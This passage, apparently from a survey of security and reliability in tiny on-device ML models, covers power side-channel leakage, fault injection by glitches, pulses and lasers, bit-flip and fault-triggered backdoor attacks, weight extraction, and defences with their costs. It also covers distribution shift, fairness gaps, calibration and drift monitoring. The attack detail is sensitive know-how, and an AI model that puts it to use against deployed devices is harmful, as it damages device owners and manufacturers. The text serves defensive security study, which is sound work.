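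The digit model is more like a real product, and the risk there is small. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of new records as training records, the attack identified 1.4% of the digit model's training records, compared with 19.7% for the CINIC-10 model. Training the digit model on 5,000 pictures instead of 2,000 lowered the attack's AUC to 0.568.

In 11 of 16 combinations of model, data and board, the attack beat one given only the model's chosen class. This is plausible because the traces contain information about the model's confidence as well as its answer. In one test, a classifier identified the chosen class from power use alone 62% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common class.

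The attacker needs the candidate record and its correct class, the model's structure, similar data for the shadow models, a way to feed the record into the device, and a unit to measure, which the attacker can buy. The best protection is to reduce overfitting before the product ships. Hiding the output or protecting only the final comparison isn't enough, because the attack still worked fairly well when the researchers removed that part of the trace.

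### What the defences cost

**Constant-time code** takes the same number of cycles whatever the data. Maji and colleagues replaced floating-point arithmetic with a fixed-point format. The time for 25 multiplications and additions rose from 6,828 to 8,541 cycles on the 8-bit chip, but fell from 8,406 to 2,258 on the Cortex-M0+ and from 7,530 to 209 on the RISC-V chip. An int8 model already uses integer arithmetic, so it mainly needs a constant-time ReLU, which adds a few cycles. That overhead is small enough for any product, but constant-time code stops only timing attacks.

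**Shuffling** randomizes the order of the multiplications or neurons in every inference, so the attacker doesn't know which part of a trace belongs to which weight. With 64 neurons in random order, the target neuron is processed at a given moment in only one of 64 inferences on average. The correlation falls by a factor of 64, and the attack needs about 4,000 times as many traces. An attacker who sums the measurements from all 64 moments can reduce that increase to about 64 times. An attack that needed 1,000 traces would then need 64,000, which would take about five hours to measure at Batina and colleagues' speed.

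Shuffling works better against Coqueret and colleagues' attack, which depends on following the same neuron through many inferences. The main drawback of shuffling is that it needs a supply of good random numbers.

**Masking** splits each secret number into random parts. The chip might split a weight of 43 into 100 and −57, multiply both by an input of 3, and add the results to get 300 − 171 = 129. It chooses a new split every time, so neither part reveals the weight by itself. An attacker can still combine measurements of both parts, but this takes many more traces.

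Batina and colleagues warn that masking could slow a network down substantially, but they didn't measure the slowdown. Splitting each value into two parts at least doubles the number of multiplications. That alone would roughly double the Arduino keyword spotter's inference time, leaving little time to generate random numbers and compute ReLU, which is harder on split values.

Two newer defences use randomness with less overhead. *MACPruning* (2025) skips the multiplications for a random selection of less important input pixels. This removes some of the leakage and shifts the rest in time, with little loss of accuracy and almost no extra computation. *PermuteV* (2025) modifies a RISC-V processor to randomly reorder the repeated steps of a calculation, which takes slightly more time and chip area.

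| Defence | Protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | Stops timing attacks but not power analysis | A few cycles for an int8 model |
| Shuffling | Attacker needs many more traces | Random numbers |
| Masking | Strongest against power analysis | At least twice the multiplications |
| *MACPruning* | Attacker needs more traces | Slight loss of accuracy |
| *PermuteV* | Attacker needs more traces | A new processor |

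A firmware update can add any of these except PermuteV to products already on sale. For most int8 models, constant-time code and shuffling are a sensible minimum, and masking is worth the overhead only for a very valuable model or very sensitive inputs. Shuffling and masking would disrupt the regular power patterns that AdvScan uses to detect adversarial examples, so a designer may have to choose between them and AdvScan.

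## Physically induced faults

An attacker who can measure a chip's power use can usually disturb the chip as well. A disturbance lasting less than a microsecond can make the processor skip an instruction or read a wrong number, even when the firmware and input are genuine. Researchers first used this technique, called fault injection, against cryptography, where comparing a faulty signature with a correct one can be enough to forge others.

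### How a fault happens

A digital circuit works only if each signal settles before the next tick of the clock. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage, which slows the transistors, and a clock glitch makes a tick come early. Both can make the processor store a value before the signal has settled. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip induces a voltage in the chip's wiring without physical contact. Laser light creates a current in the transistors it hits and can change a single bit, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's package first.

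Clock glitches, voltage glitches and lasers have all made processors skip instructions, according to *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014). The damage depends on which instruction the processor skips. *DeepBaR* (2024) describes how skipping one jump inside ReLU forces a neuron's output to zero, whatever its input. In other attacks, a clock glitch ended the final layer's loop after the first class, so the device chose that class for every input.

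| What the fault changes | How long the effect usually lasts |
|---|---|
| An instruction, or a number on its way from flash | One inference or less |
| A number in working memory | Until the program overwrites or reloads it |
| The chip's control circuits | Until a restart |

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, measured these differences on a USB accelerator much more powerful than a microcontroller. At the accelerator's most sensitive spots, 18% to 31% of single pulses cut accuracy below 5%, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. Other pulses froze the device until they cut its power. Pulses also corrupted the model while the device was idle, so checking a model only when it loads isn't enough. A microcontroller that reads its weights directly from flash is less exposed to this corruption because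 it keeps no long-lived copy of them in working memory.

### One wrong bit

In the earlier rounding example, the weight 0.2134 was stored in int8 as 43, with a scale of 0.005. In binary, 43 is 00101011, where the leftmost bit has a place value of −128. A 32-bit floating-point number instead has a sign, an exponent that sets a power of two, and a fraction.

| Format | Bit flipped | Value before | Value after |
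|---|---|---|---|
| int8 | Lowest | 0.215 | 0.210 |
| int8 | Second highest | 0.215 | 0.535 |
| int8 | Highest | 0.215 | −0.425 |
| Floating point | Lowest | 0.2134 | 0.2134 (changes by about 0.00000001) |
| Floating point | Sign | 0.2134 | −0.2134 |
| Floating point | Highest in the exponent | 0.2134 | About 7 × 10³⁷ |

A single bit flip can change the int8 weight by at most 128 steps, or 0.64. Flipping the floating-point exponent bit produces a number so large that it dominates the calculation.

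### Simulated flips and real chips

Most studies of bit flips change the bits in software. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) cites an attack that cut a quantized ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. This shows how much damage a few well-chosen flips can do, but not that an attacker could produce them. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) makes the same criticism of an earlier attack. That attack used floating-point models instead of the 8-bit ones common on small devices.

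*DeepLaser* (2018) used a laser to skip instructions in the activation functions of a neural network on an 8-bit microcontroller. The attack took 5 to 15 faults and worked less well on networks with more neurons. *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) used electromagnetic pulses and a laser on a 32-bit Cortex-M4. Skipping one instruction could end a convolution early or corrupt a bias, and so change the network's output.

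In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) used a laser to change weights on a Cortex-M3 as the processor read them from flash. The laser could turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse, and the stored weights stayed intact. Five wrong bits cut a flower classifier's accuracy from 96% to about 30%, roughly the same as guessing among its three classes.

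That network had only four hidden neurons. The researchers also milled away the chip's packaging and added a signal to the program to time the laser. With one laser spot, they could reach only a quarter of the weights during an inference. They present the work as a method for security testing. It is stronger evidence that such faults are possible than that thieves or vandals will use them.

### One pulse, four number formats

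Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, used real electromagnetic faults to compare number formats for model weights. They put blocks of weights in a separate 4 MB SRAM chip, hit it with one pulse, read back the damaged weights and ran the model on a graphics card rather than a microcontroller. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, each with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights and 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights. The models sorted photos into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy.

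The last three columns show accuracy after a pulse damaged a block near the front, middle or back of the network.

| Model and format | Undamaged | Front | Middle | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, int8 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34, int8 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, int8 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, int4 | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
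| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit float | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, int8 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, int4 | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

The accuracy of the floating-point ResNets also fell to about the level of guessing. In the 32-bit models, about 1.3% of the weights in a damaged block became NaN ("not a number"), a special value that integers don't have. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

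Despite the title, these faults affected far more than one bit. A pulse changed about 7.5% of the bits in a 4 MB int8 block, or roughly 2.5 million. VGG-11 survived damage in the middle because the block held only a small part of a 98 MB layer. A 52.5 KB keyword model would fit entirely in such a block, so one pulse could damage all its layers. The result supports int8 over floating point, but it doesn't show that a tiny int8 model would survive.

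The explanation for int8's advantage also has a flaw. Many damaged bytes took one of the two highest byte values. Breier and colleagues say this pushes an integer weight to its maximum, but in the signed format they describe, those bytes represent −2 and −1, so the fault left those weights close to zero. A chip with a different fault pattern might harm an int8 model more.

### A backdoor that waits for a fault

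A backdoor ordinarily needs a trigger in the input, but Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, built one triggered by a physical fault. They tested it on two microcontrollers with Cortex-M4 processors, one of which is the chip on the NUCLEO board that runs the TinyML benchmark's reference models.

The researchers first looked for a fault that reliably changed one byte of a feature map, the grid of numbers that a convolutional layer passes on. A well-timed pulse during a multiplication set one byte to 127. They then trained the network with that byte set to 127 in 10% of the examples, which they labelled with the target class. The trained model worked normally until a fault set that byte to 127. They could also plant the backdoor in an already trained digit-recognition model, without training data, by rewriting some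 of its weights, but this lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points.

The table shows how often an attempt produced the intended fault and how many of four backdoor detectors flagged the model. Once the fault occurred, the model predicted the target class every time.

| Where the fault acts | Pictures | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch | Detectors that flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
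| Input pixel | Digits | 34.3% | 32.2% | 4 |
| First layer | Digits | 20.2% | 99.9% | 3 |
| Second layer | Digits | 17.8% | 100.0% | 1 |
| Second layer | CIFAR-10 photos | 5.8% | 100.0% | 0 |

The detectors failed on deeper triggers mainly because they rely on patterns in the input, and these faults leave the input unchanged. Hommes and colleagues adapted STRIP by injecting the fault during its test, which allowed it to detect the backdoor but also made it reject almost every normal input.

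For tiny models, a developer could run a simpler search on a PC by setting each intermediate value to 127 in turn and checking whether the model then assigns every picture to the same class. With 10,000 values and ten pictures for each, that takes 100,000 inferences, which is practical for a small network. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and it would miss triggers that need several changed values.

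The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must plant the backdoor before the product ships, practise on an identical chip, and then get close to the victim's device while it runs. The experiments also used signals added to the program to mark when each operation began. Without these, an attacker would have to work out the timing from outside, perhaps from the chip's power use. The near-perfect voltage results came from a board made for such experiments, whereas ordinary products have capacitors that smooth out brief dips in voltage.

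### Flips without knowing the weights

Int8 models contain some 32-bit numbers, including each neuron's bias, which is stored in the same format as the sum it is added to. If the inputs have a scale of 0.02 and the weights have a scale of 0.005, the bias has a scale of 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. Flipping the highest bit of that bias changes its value by 2³¹ × 0.0001, or about 215,000, while flipping a bit in an int8 weight changes that weight by at most 0.64.

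*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty et al., 2026) showed that an attacker who knows only a network's structure, and none of its weights, can target its biases, because a flip almost anywhere in them is useful. In simulations of six image and sound models, at most 32 flips reduced each model's accuracy to chance in at least 89.8% of runs. For a keyword spotter with 22,600 parameters, the typical successful run took two to four flips.

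The researchers then carried out the attack on an Intel server, not a microcontroller. The keyword spotter's median accuracy fell from 92.0% to 9.0%, and a person detector's fell from 85.4% to 50.2%, close to the 50% that guessing gives.

They caused the flips with Rowhammer, which exploits a weakness of DRAM, the main memory of phones and PCs. DRAM stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it regularly. Reading one row of cells over and over makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and some cells lose their bits before the next refresh. SRAM and flash work differently. SRAM's transistors keep restoring each bit while the power is on, and flash traps its charge behind insulation. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, therefore rule out Rowhammer for microcontrollers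 that keep their models in flash.

Some microcontroller boards do have external DRAM, but Rowhammer also needs a hostile program on the same device. On a chip without memory protection, such a program could directly overwrite any weights held in working memory. The weakness in the biases carries over to microcontrollers more easily than Rowhammer, since microcontroller runtimes also store biases in 32 bits. An attacker would have to alter the biases with a laser or a pulse, and nobody has shown that this works as well as Rowhammer.

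### Learning weights from harmless faults

Faults can also reveal a model's weights. Hector and colleagues use a laser fault that sets a bit of a weight to 1. If the bit was 0, the weight changes and the output may change too, but if it was already 1, nothing changes. In this safe-error attack, the attacker infers the bit's value from whether the fault affects the output.

For example, a weight of 43 is stored as 00101011. Setting its highest bit turns it into −85, so if the scores change, the attacker learns that the bit was 0 and the weight wasn't negative. If the weight is already −85, the same fault changes nothing. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the bit was already 1, because ReLU or rounding can hide a real change, so the researchers searched for inputs that make changes visible.

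With about 1,500 of these inputs, they recovered at least 90% of the most significant bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 89,440 weights. They then trained a copy on 8% of the original training data, using the recovered bits to limit each weight's range. The copy was almost as accurate as the original.

This was a simulation based on laser experiments with real chips. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* reports single-bit faults in the embedded flash of chips from two manufacturers, without damaging the stored data. But the full attack would be slow. Testing the highest bit of every weight with every input takes 134 million inferences. An attacker can stop testing a bit as soon as the output changes, but the output never changes for a negative weight. If half the weights are negative, those alone need 67 million inferences, or 78 days at ten a second.

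The attacker must also know the network's structure and see its exact scores, so hiding the scores should help. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) extracts weights more directly by flipping the signs of intermediate results. If a product of 6 becomes −6, the sum falls by 12, and an attacker who knows the input can calculate the weight. The attack recovered weights almost exactly, but in software that used 64-bit numbers, which reveal much more than the 8-bit scores of a microcontroller.

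### What the defences catch

| Defence | What it catches | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One wrong bit per word | Larger errors and skipped instructions | About 22% more memory for 32-bit words |
| Voltage and clock monitors | Glitches in the supply or clock | Lasers and some local pulses | A small circuit, and a reset after each alarm |
| Weight checksums | Lasting changes to stored weights | Errors during a single read, skipped instructions | Little time and memory |
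| A stored test input | Lasting damage that changes its answer | Brief faults | One extra inference per check |
| Repeated computation | Most single faults in the protected step | Two matching faults | Two to ten times the work |
| Fault-aware training | Nothing, but it limits the damage | Well-chosen flips | Extra training, nothing on the device |

Error-correcting memory suits accidental errors better than attacks. If a pulse changed 7.5% of bits, spread evenly, a 32-bit word would have 2.4 wrong bits on average, more than the usual code can correct. Error correction does work well against a safe-error attack that forces one bit to 1, because the output stays the same whether the bit was originally 0 or 1. Other defences can make that attack easier. For example, if a device resets whenever it detects a wrong weight, the reset reveals that the bit was 0.

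**Checksums** can require little computation and memory. One called RADAR detected 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18 with about 1% more computation and 5.6 KB of memory. At ten clock cycles per byte, checking the whole keyword model would take about 7 milliseconds on an 80 MHz chip. Unlike someone who forges an update, an attacker who disturbs the memory usually can't also write a matching checksum. But if a laser changes a weight only as the processor reads it, a later check won't detect the change.

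The checksum must include the biases. Abumandour and colleagues point out that many defences cover only the 8-bit weights. In their keyword spotter, all the 32-bit numbers, including the biases, take up only about 2.4 KB, so a developer could store a second copy and compare the two before each inference. Limiting the size of activations, a common alternative, did not reduce their attack's success, because int8 models already limit it.

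Repeating a calculation catches brief faults that checksums miss. The simplest version runs the whole model twice and compares the answers, which doubles the running time. The comparison won't detect errors in the stored weights, though, because both answers will be wrong in the same way.

Hommes and colleagues tested a version that also adds random numbers. To copy a pixel of 73, the chip might calculate (73 + 20) − 20 and (73 + 51) − 51, then compare the results. The check detected a fault in 21.4% of 500 attempts, and no single fault got past it. An attacker who can produce two well-timed faults may still succeed. Protecting a multiplication this way takes ten instructions instead of one, so the Arduino keyword spotter described earlier could need around three seconds to process one second of sound. The method is therefore practical only for a few critical steps, such as the final decision.

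Some checks add almost no overhead. The probabilities from a final softmax layer should add up to about 1, and the program can count how many times its loop ran. Either check can detect the skipped loop that makes a device always choose the first class.

Monitoring the network's activity can catch more kinds of fault, but it needs new hardware. Rahaman and colleagues report detecting up to 98% of bit-flip attacks on vision models while using less than 3% more energy and adding about 10% more delay. They designed the monitor for larger AI accelerators, and a microcontroller without that hardware would have to do the same analysis in software.

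### Compared with easier attacks

Voltage and clock glitching need the cheapest equipment. Hector and colleagues rate both electromagnetic pulses and lasers as moderate to high in cost, but Breier and colleagues used what they call a low-cost pulse generator and positioned it with a converted 3D printer. Skill and access are often bigger obstacles than price, because the attacker has to find the right place and moment to inject the fault, usually by testing on a spare unit first.

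| Aim | Using a fault | Usually easier |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | Disturb the victim's device at the right moment | Play a sound or show the camera an altered object |
| Lasting damage to the model | Corrupt the memory | Write to unprotected flash or send a false update |
| Stop the device | Crash it | Remove the battery |
| Copy the model | Run millions of faulty inferences | Read an open debug port or query the model |
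| Get past a lock or secure boot | Skip or corrupt the check | Often nothing, if the chip has no known flaw |

Huckelberry and colleagues rate fault injection slightly below writing to memory, only because faults are harder to produce. The lower rating seems right for attacks on a model's answers, which the attacker has to carry out beside the victim's device. But an attacker can get past a lock on a purchased unit and use the results against other units. A manufacturer with limited memory and processing time should therefore protect the start-up check and the readout lock before protecting the multiplications inside the model.

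## Failures that need no attacker

A device can also give wrong answers when nobody has interfered with it. Its model learned from one set of recordings or pictures, and its published accuracy holds only for similar inputs. Pavan and colleagues report that models trained on curated datasets often do worse in the field because the data there rarely match the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift.

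### Where the mismatch comes from

Some of the mismatch exists from the first day. *Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset for person detection, points out that TinyML cameras have to cope with poor light, long distances and partly hidden people, conditions that ordinary test pictures don't represent well. Units also differ, so a threshold tuned on the prototype may work badly on a unit with a less sensitive microphone.

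Other mismatches develop later. A lens gets dirty, a neighbour installs a floodlight, or a pressure sensor's readings creep upwards as it ages. Researchers call such changes concept drift when they continue throughout a device's life.

Preprocessing errors can affect every unit at once. Suppose a person detector expects pixels between 0 and 1, stored as int8 with a scale of 1/255 and a zero point of −128. The firmware should subtract 128 from each camera byte. If the programmer forgets, the processor reads bytes above 127 as negative numbers:

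| Camera byte | Correct int8 value | Model reads | Value without the subtraction | Model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (bright) | 72 | 0.78 | −56 | 0.28 |
| 50 (dark) | −78 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.70 |

If the firmware preprocesses data differently from the training software, the program runs without an error message but gives poor answers. The TinyML benchmark won't reveal this mistake because it leaves preprocessing out of its measurements. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) also leaves it out, using features that were computed on another machine and stored in the microcontroller's flash. A developer can find such errors by running one raw recording through both the training software and the firmware and comparing the resulting numbers.

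### What a 1% error rate means

A keyword spotter that runs once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If 1% of them are false alarms, it activates wrongly 864 times a day. If the owner says the wake phrase 20 times that day and the device catches 19, only 19 of its 883 activations are genuine, about 2%.

To limit false alarms to one a day, the model needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, and a short test can't confirm a rate that low. A model with no false alarms in 1,000 clips could still have a true rate of 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence, or 259 false alarms a day. The developer therefore needs to test the model on days of ordinary household sound.

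Requiring two detections in a row would cut the 864 false detections to about nine if the errors were independent. They usually aren't, because a television that triggers the detector once may do so again a second later. The rule would also miss some genuine commands.

### Unequal accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a model that works poorly for some of its users. Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, trained 17,280 keyword models on five collections of speech in four languages. They varied the network, the sampling rate and the sound features, and compared results for men and women. For each group $g$ they computed

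$$\text{bias}_g = \ln\left(\frac{\text{performance}_g}{\text{overall performance}}\right)$$

and added the absolute values. If one group is above the average and the other below it, the total is the logarithm of the ratio between them. A total of 0.04 therefore means that the model performs about 4% better for one group.

A smaller network and a lower sampling rate (8 kHz instead of 16 kHz) both reduced accuracy and usually widened the accuracy gap between men and women. A developer short of memory or power is likely to make these choices. Most models were more accurate for men, but those trained on Kinyarwanda were more accurate for women. Four of the five collections had nearly equal numbers of clips from men and women, so balancing the data didn't remove the gap.

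Pruning up to half of the weights did little harm. With 90% pruned and a very small learning rate, the median accuracy score fell by more than 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the bias total rose by 0.18, which corresponds to a gap of about 20% in a model that started with none. The experiments didn't cover rounding to int8.

Hutiri and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the smallest gap among those within 1.5% of the best accuracy. For the small network at 8 kHz, this cut the bias total from 0.041 to 0.0018, while the accuracy score fell only from 0.778 to 0.775. The improvement is probably exaggerated, because they had 864 candidates and seem to have selected and scored them on the same test clips. Only about 1,500 of those clips came from women, so chance could shift the gap by about a percentage point. The method adds no overhead on the device, but a developer should check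 the chosen model on new speakers.

*OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026) measures how a Spanish wake-phrase detector's performance differs by speakers' sex, age and accent. Varying the training recordings and transferring knowledge from large speech models substantially reduced these differences. Neither method requires knowing the training speakers' sex, age or accent, which suits a developer who wants to collect little personal data. Checking whether the gap has closed still requires these details for the test speakers.

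For cameras, *Wake Vision* provides separate test sets for distance, lighting, perceived gender and perceived age, because errors on small groups barely affect an overall score. About 2.2% of the labels in its main validation and test sets are wrong, so a gap of a point or two between groups may come partly from labeling errors.

### Coarse pictures and darker faces

Butt and colleagues sorted about 5,200 test faces by skin tone and about 5,100 by gender, judging both from appearance. They then tested their emotion classifier on pictures with one to four bits per colour value. At one bit, accuracy fell much further for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and further for men than for women.

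This bias came from the coarse input pictures, which had as few as two levels per colour, whereas an int8 model can take pictures with 256. The precision of the weights is a separate setting, and the experiment doesn't show that int8 weights cause such bias.

Butt and colleagues suggest that darker faces lose more detail because their features have lower contrast. For example, a lip edge between pixels of 0.30 and 0.38 disappears because both values fall below the one-bit cutoff of 0.5, while an edge between 0.30 and 0.62 survives. The researchers measured lower contrast in the darker faces, but they present the explanation as a conjecture and warn that lighting or background may also contribute.

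Brightness could matter as much as contrast. Pixels of 0.05 and 0.45 differ greatly, but both fall below the cutoff and become 0. Repeating the test with a cutoff adjusted to each picture's brightness would help separate the two explanations.

### Why nobody notices

In *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors*, Stewart, Warden and colleagues (2023) built a person sensor that reports its result as a single byte and neither stores nor transmits pictures. This protects privacy, but if the sensor stops recognising people in raincoats, there are no pictures to reveal the problem. Owners complain about false alarms, but the sensor keeps no record of visitors it misses. It can't calculate its own accuracy because it has no correct labels to compare its results with. If it rarely connects to a network, the manufacturer may not learn of the problem for years.

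Counters are a low-bandwidth compromise. A keyword spotter could count how often it chose each of its twelve outputs and how often its confidence fell into each of ten ranges. At four bytes per counter, a day's record takes 88 bytes, which fits in two LoRaWAN messages even at the slowest setting. The manufacturer could see a sudden change in the counts, but not whether the microphone is failing or the family is on holiday. Anyone else who can read the daily counts could also use them to infer that the family is away.

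### Confidence, calibration and rejection

Most classifiers produce a score for each class, and the highest score serves as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into confidence ranges and averages the mismatch:

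$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in range $b$. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| 80% | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.02. The model's overall accuracy is 90.1%. If the device answers only when its confidence is in the top range and reports "unsure" otherwise, its accuracy rises to 97%, but it leaves a fifth of the inputs undecided.

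A model that is well calibrated on clean data may not stay calibrated on corrupted data. In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) tested image classifiers on pictures corrupted with noise, blur and simulated weather. The largest of four networks fell from 89% accuracy to 25%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.43. Ghanathe and Wilton conclude that smaller networks are less overconfident, which would favor TinyML. The trend isn't steady, though, since the smallest network's ECE on corrupted pictures was 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 of the two middle ones.

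Inputs from outside the task can be worse. When Ghanathe and Wilton showed a digit classifier pictures of clothing, the model's confidence separated them from correctly classified digits with an AUC of only 0.07, meaning that in about 93% of pairs of one clothing picture and one digit, the model was more confident about the clothing.

Attackers can also use confidence scores to craft adversarial examples or infer whether a particular example was in the training data. A device can keep the score internal and report only "unsure", but an attacker can still search for inputs that trigger or avoid that response. Someone can also deliberately cause rejections by making noise. The designer therefore has to decide what the device does when it is unsure. A lock should probably stay shut, while a fall detector might ask the wearer whether they are hurt.

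### Monitors that fit on the chip

The simplest drift monitor averages the model's confidence in its last 100 answers and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. At one byte each, the confidence scores take up about 100 bytes of memory. The monitor works only if confidence falls along with accuracy, so researchers have looked for better signals.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble indicates uncertainty, but several models take more memory than one. Ghanathe and Wilton tried to fit two kinds of image-classifier ensemble on a chip with 256 KB of flash and 64 KB of working memory. One exceeded the chip's memory by 1.9 KB and the other by 270 KB. Their method, QUTE, adds several small output layers to a single network and averages their answers. For an image classifier, this took about 8,200 extra parameters, roughly 8 KB at int8, compared with 397,000 for the larger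 ensemble.

*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) estimates a network's uncertainty from its internal activations. Small added layers predict the activations of one layer from those of the layer before. If a prediction is $\mu$, its usual spread is $\sigma$ and the actual activation is $a$, the surprise is $((a-\mu)/\sigma)^2$. With a prediction of 10 and a spread of 2, an activation of 11 gives a surprise of 0.25 and an activation of 18 gives 16. SNAP-UQ averages these values and converts the result to an uncertainty score, without a second inference.

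The table gives the costs for a keyword model on the smaller of two microcontrollers:

| Method | Flash | Working memory | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 140 KB | 60 KB | 170 ms | 6.0 mJ |
| Several separate models | 210 KB | 86 KB | 200 ms | 7.3 mJ |
| Outputs at several depths | 320 KB | 104 KB | 240 ms | 8.6 mJ |
| SNAP-UQ | 118 KB | 51 KB | 113 ms | 4.7 mJ |

Adding layers can't by itself make a model smaller and faster, so the comparison with plain confidence probably reflects differences in how the researchers built the programs. Their other estimate, a few tens of kilobytes of flash and less than 2% more multiplications, is more believable, but that much flash is still a lot for a chip with 128 KB.

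For speech, SNAP-UQ performed modestly better than plain confidence. Plain confidence rated a wrong answer as less certain than a right one 90% of the time, and SNAP-UQ did so 94% of the time. When corrupted sound lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 86.0%, SNAP-UQ typically raised an alarm after 41 inputs, compared with 67 for plain confidence. On a measure that accounts for both missed accuracy drops and false alarms, SNAP-UQ scored 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for plain confidence, so it would still make many mistakes. Both teams used artificial corruption, so it is unclear how well these monitors would detect the gradual deterioration of a sensor over years.

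Someone also has to respond when an alarm reports drift. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* calls retraining the obvious remedy, but retraining usually needs correct labels, which are scarce in the field. If the cause is a dirty lens or a failing sensor, cleaning or replacing it may be better than retraining the model to accept bad readings.

### Explanations before installation

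Explanation methods can reveal that a model relies on the wrong part of its input. SHAP, the tool Butt and colleagues used, hides different combinations of parts and compares the model's scores. Suppose a model's score for "happy" is 0.2 with the eyes and mouth both hidden, 0.3 with only the eyes visible, 0.5 with only the mouth visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Showing the mouth adds 0.3 if the eyes are hidden and 0.6 if they are visible, an average of 0.45. The same calculation gives the eyes 0.25, and the two contributions add up to the total rise of 0.7.

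Twenty parts give about a million combinations, so SHAP tests only a sample. Even a sample takes many extra inferences, so SHAP should run on a PC, where they use none of the device's resources.

The emotion classifier relied mainly on the eyes, nose, lips and jaw, but the background also influenced it slightly, so it may fail in a different room. The researchers judged the explanations by eye, using tens of pictures per class, and didn't test whether these predicted actual failures. Explanations can suggest which conditions to test, but the classifier still needs to be tested under those conditions.

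### Datasheets for sensors with built-in models

An ordinary sensor comes with a datasheet that lists its range, accuracy and power use. *Machine Learning Sensors* (2022) proposed extending the datasheet for sensors that contain a model, with added sections on the training data, the model, privacy, security and the performance of the complete device.

Stewart and colleagues wrote such a datasheet for their person sensor. They mounted three identical units on a wall and tested them on 38 volunteers at 1, 3 and 5 metres under different lighting. Lighting made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply between 3 and 5 metres. The sensor worked slightly better for men than for women, and better for people with lighter skin. These gaps justify a larger test but aren't reliable measurements, because only 14 volunteers were women, only five had dark skin, and the researchers didn't account for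 differences in clothing.

The datasheet also discloses that the training pictures show people who hadn't consented, that nobody maintains the collection, and that the sensor has no security mechanisms. A commercial partner withheld details of its data, model and training from its own version.

A datasheet's reliability depends on the company that writes it, so Stewart and colleagues suggest certification by an independent body. A single model update can also make the datasheet out of date. Manufacturers should state which model version each result applies to and repeat the tests before releasing a new version. An installer can use the distance result alone to place this sensor where visitors come within about three metres.
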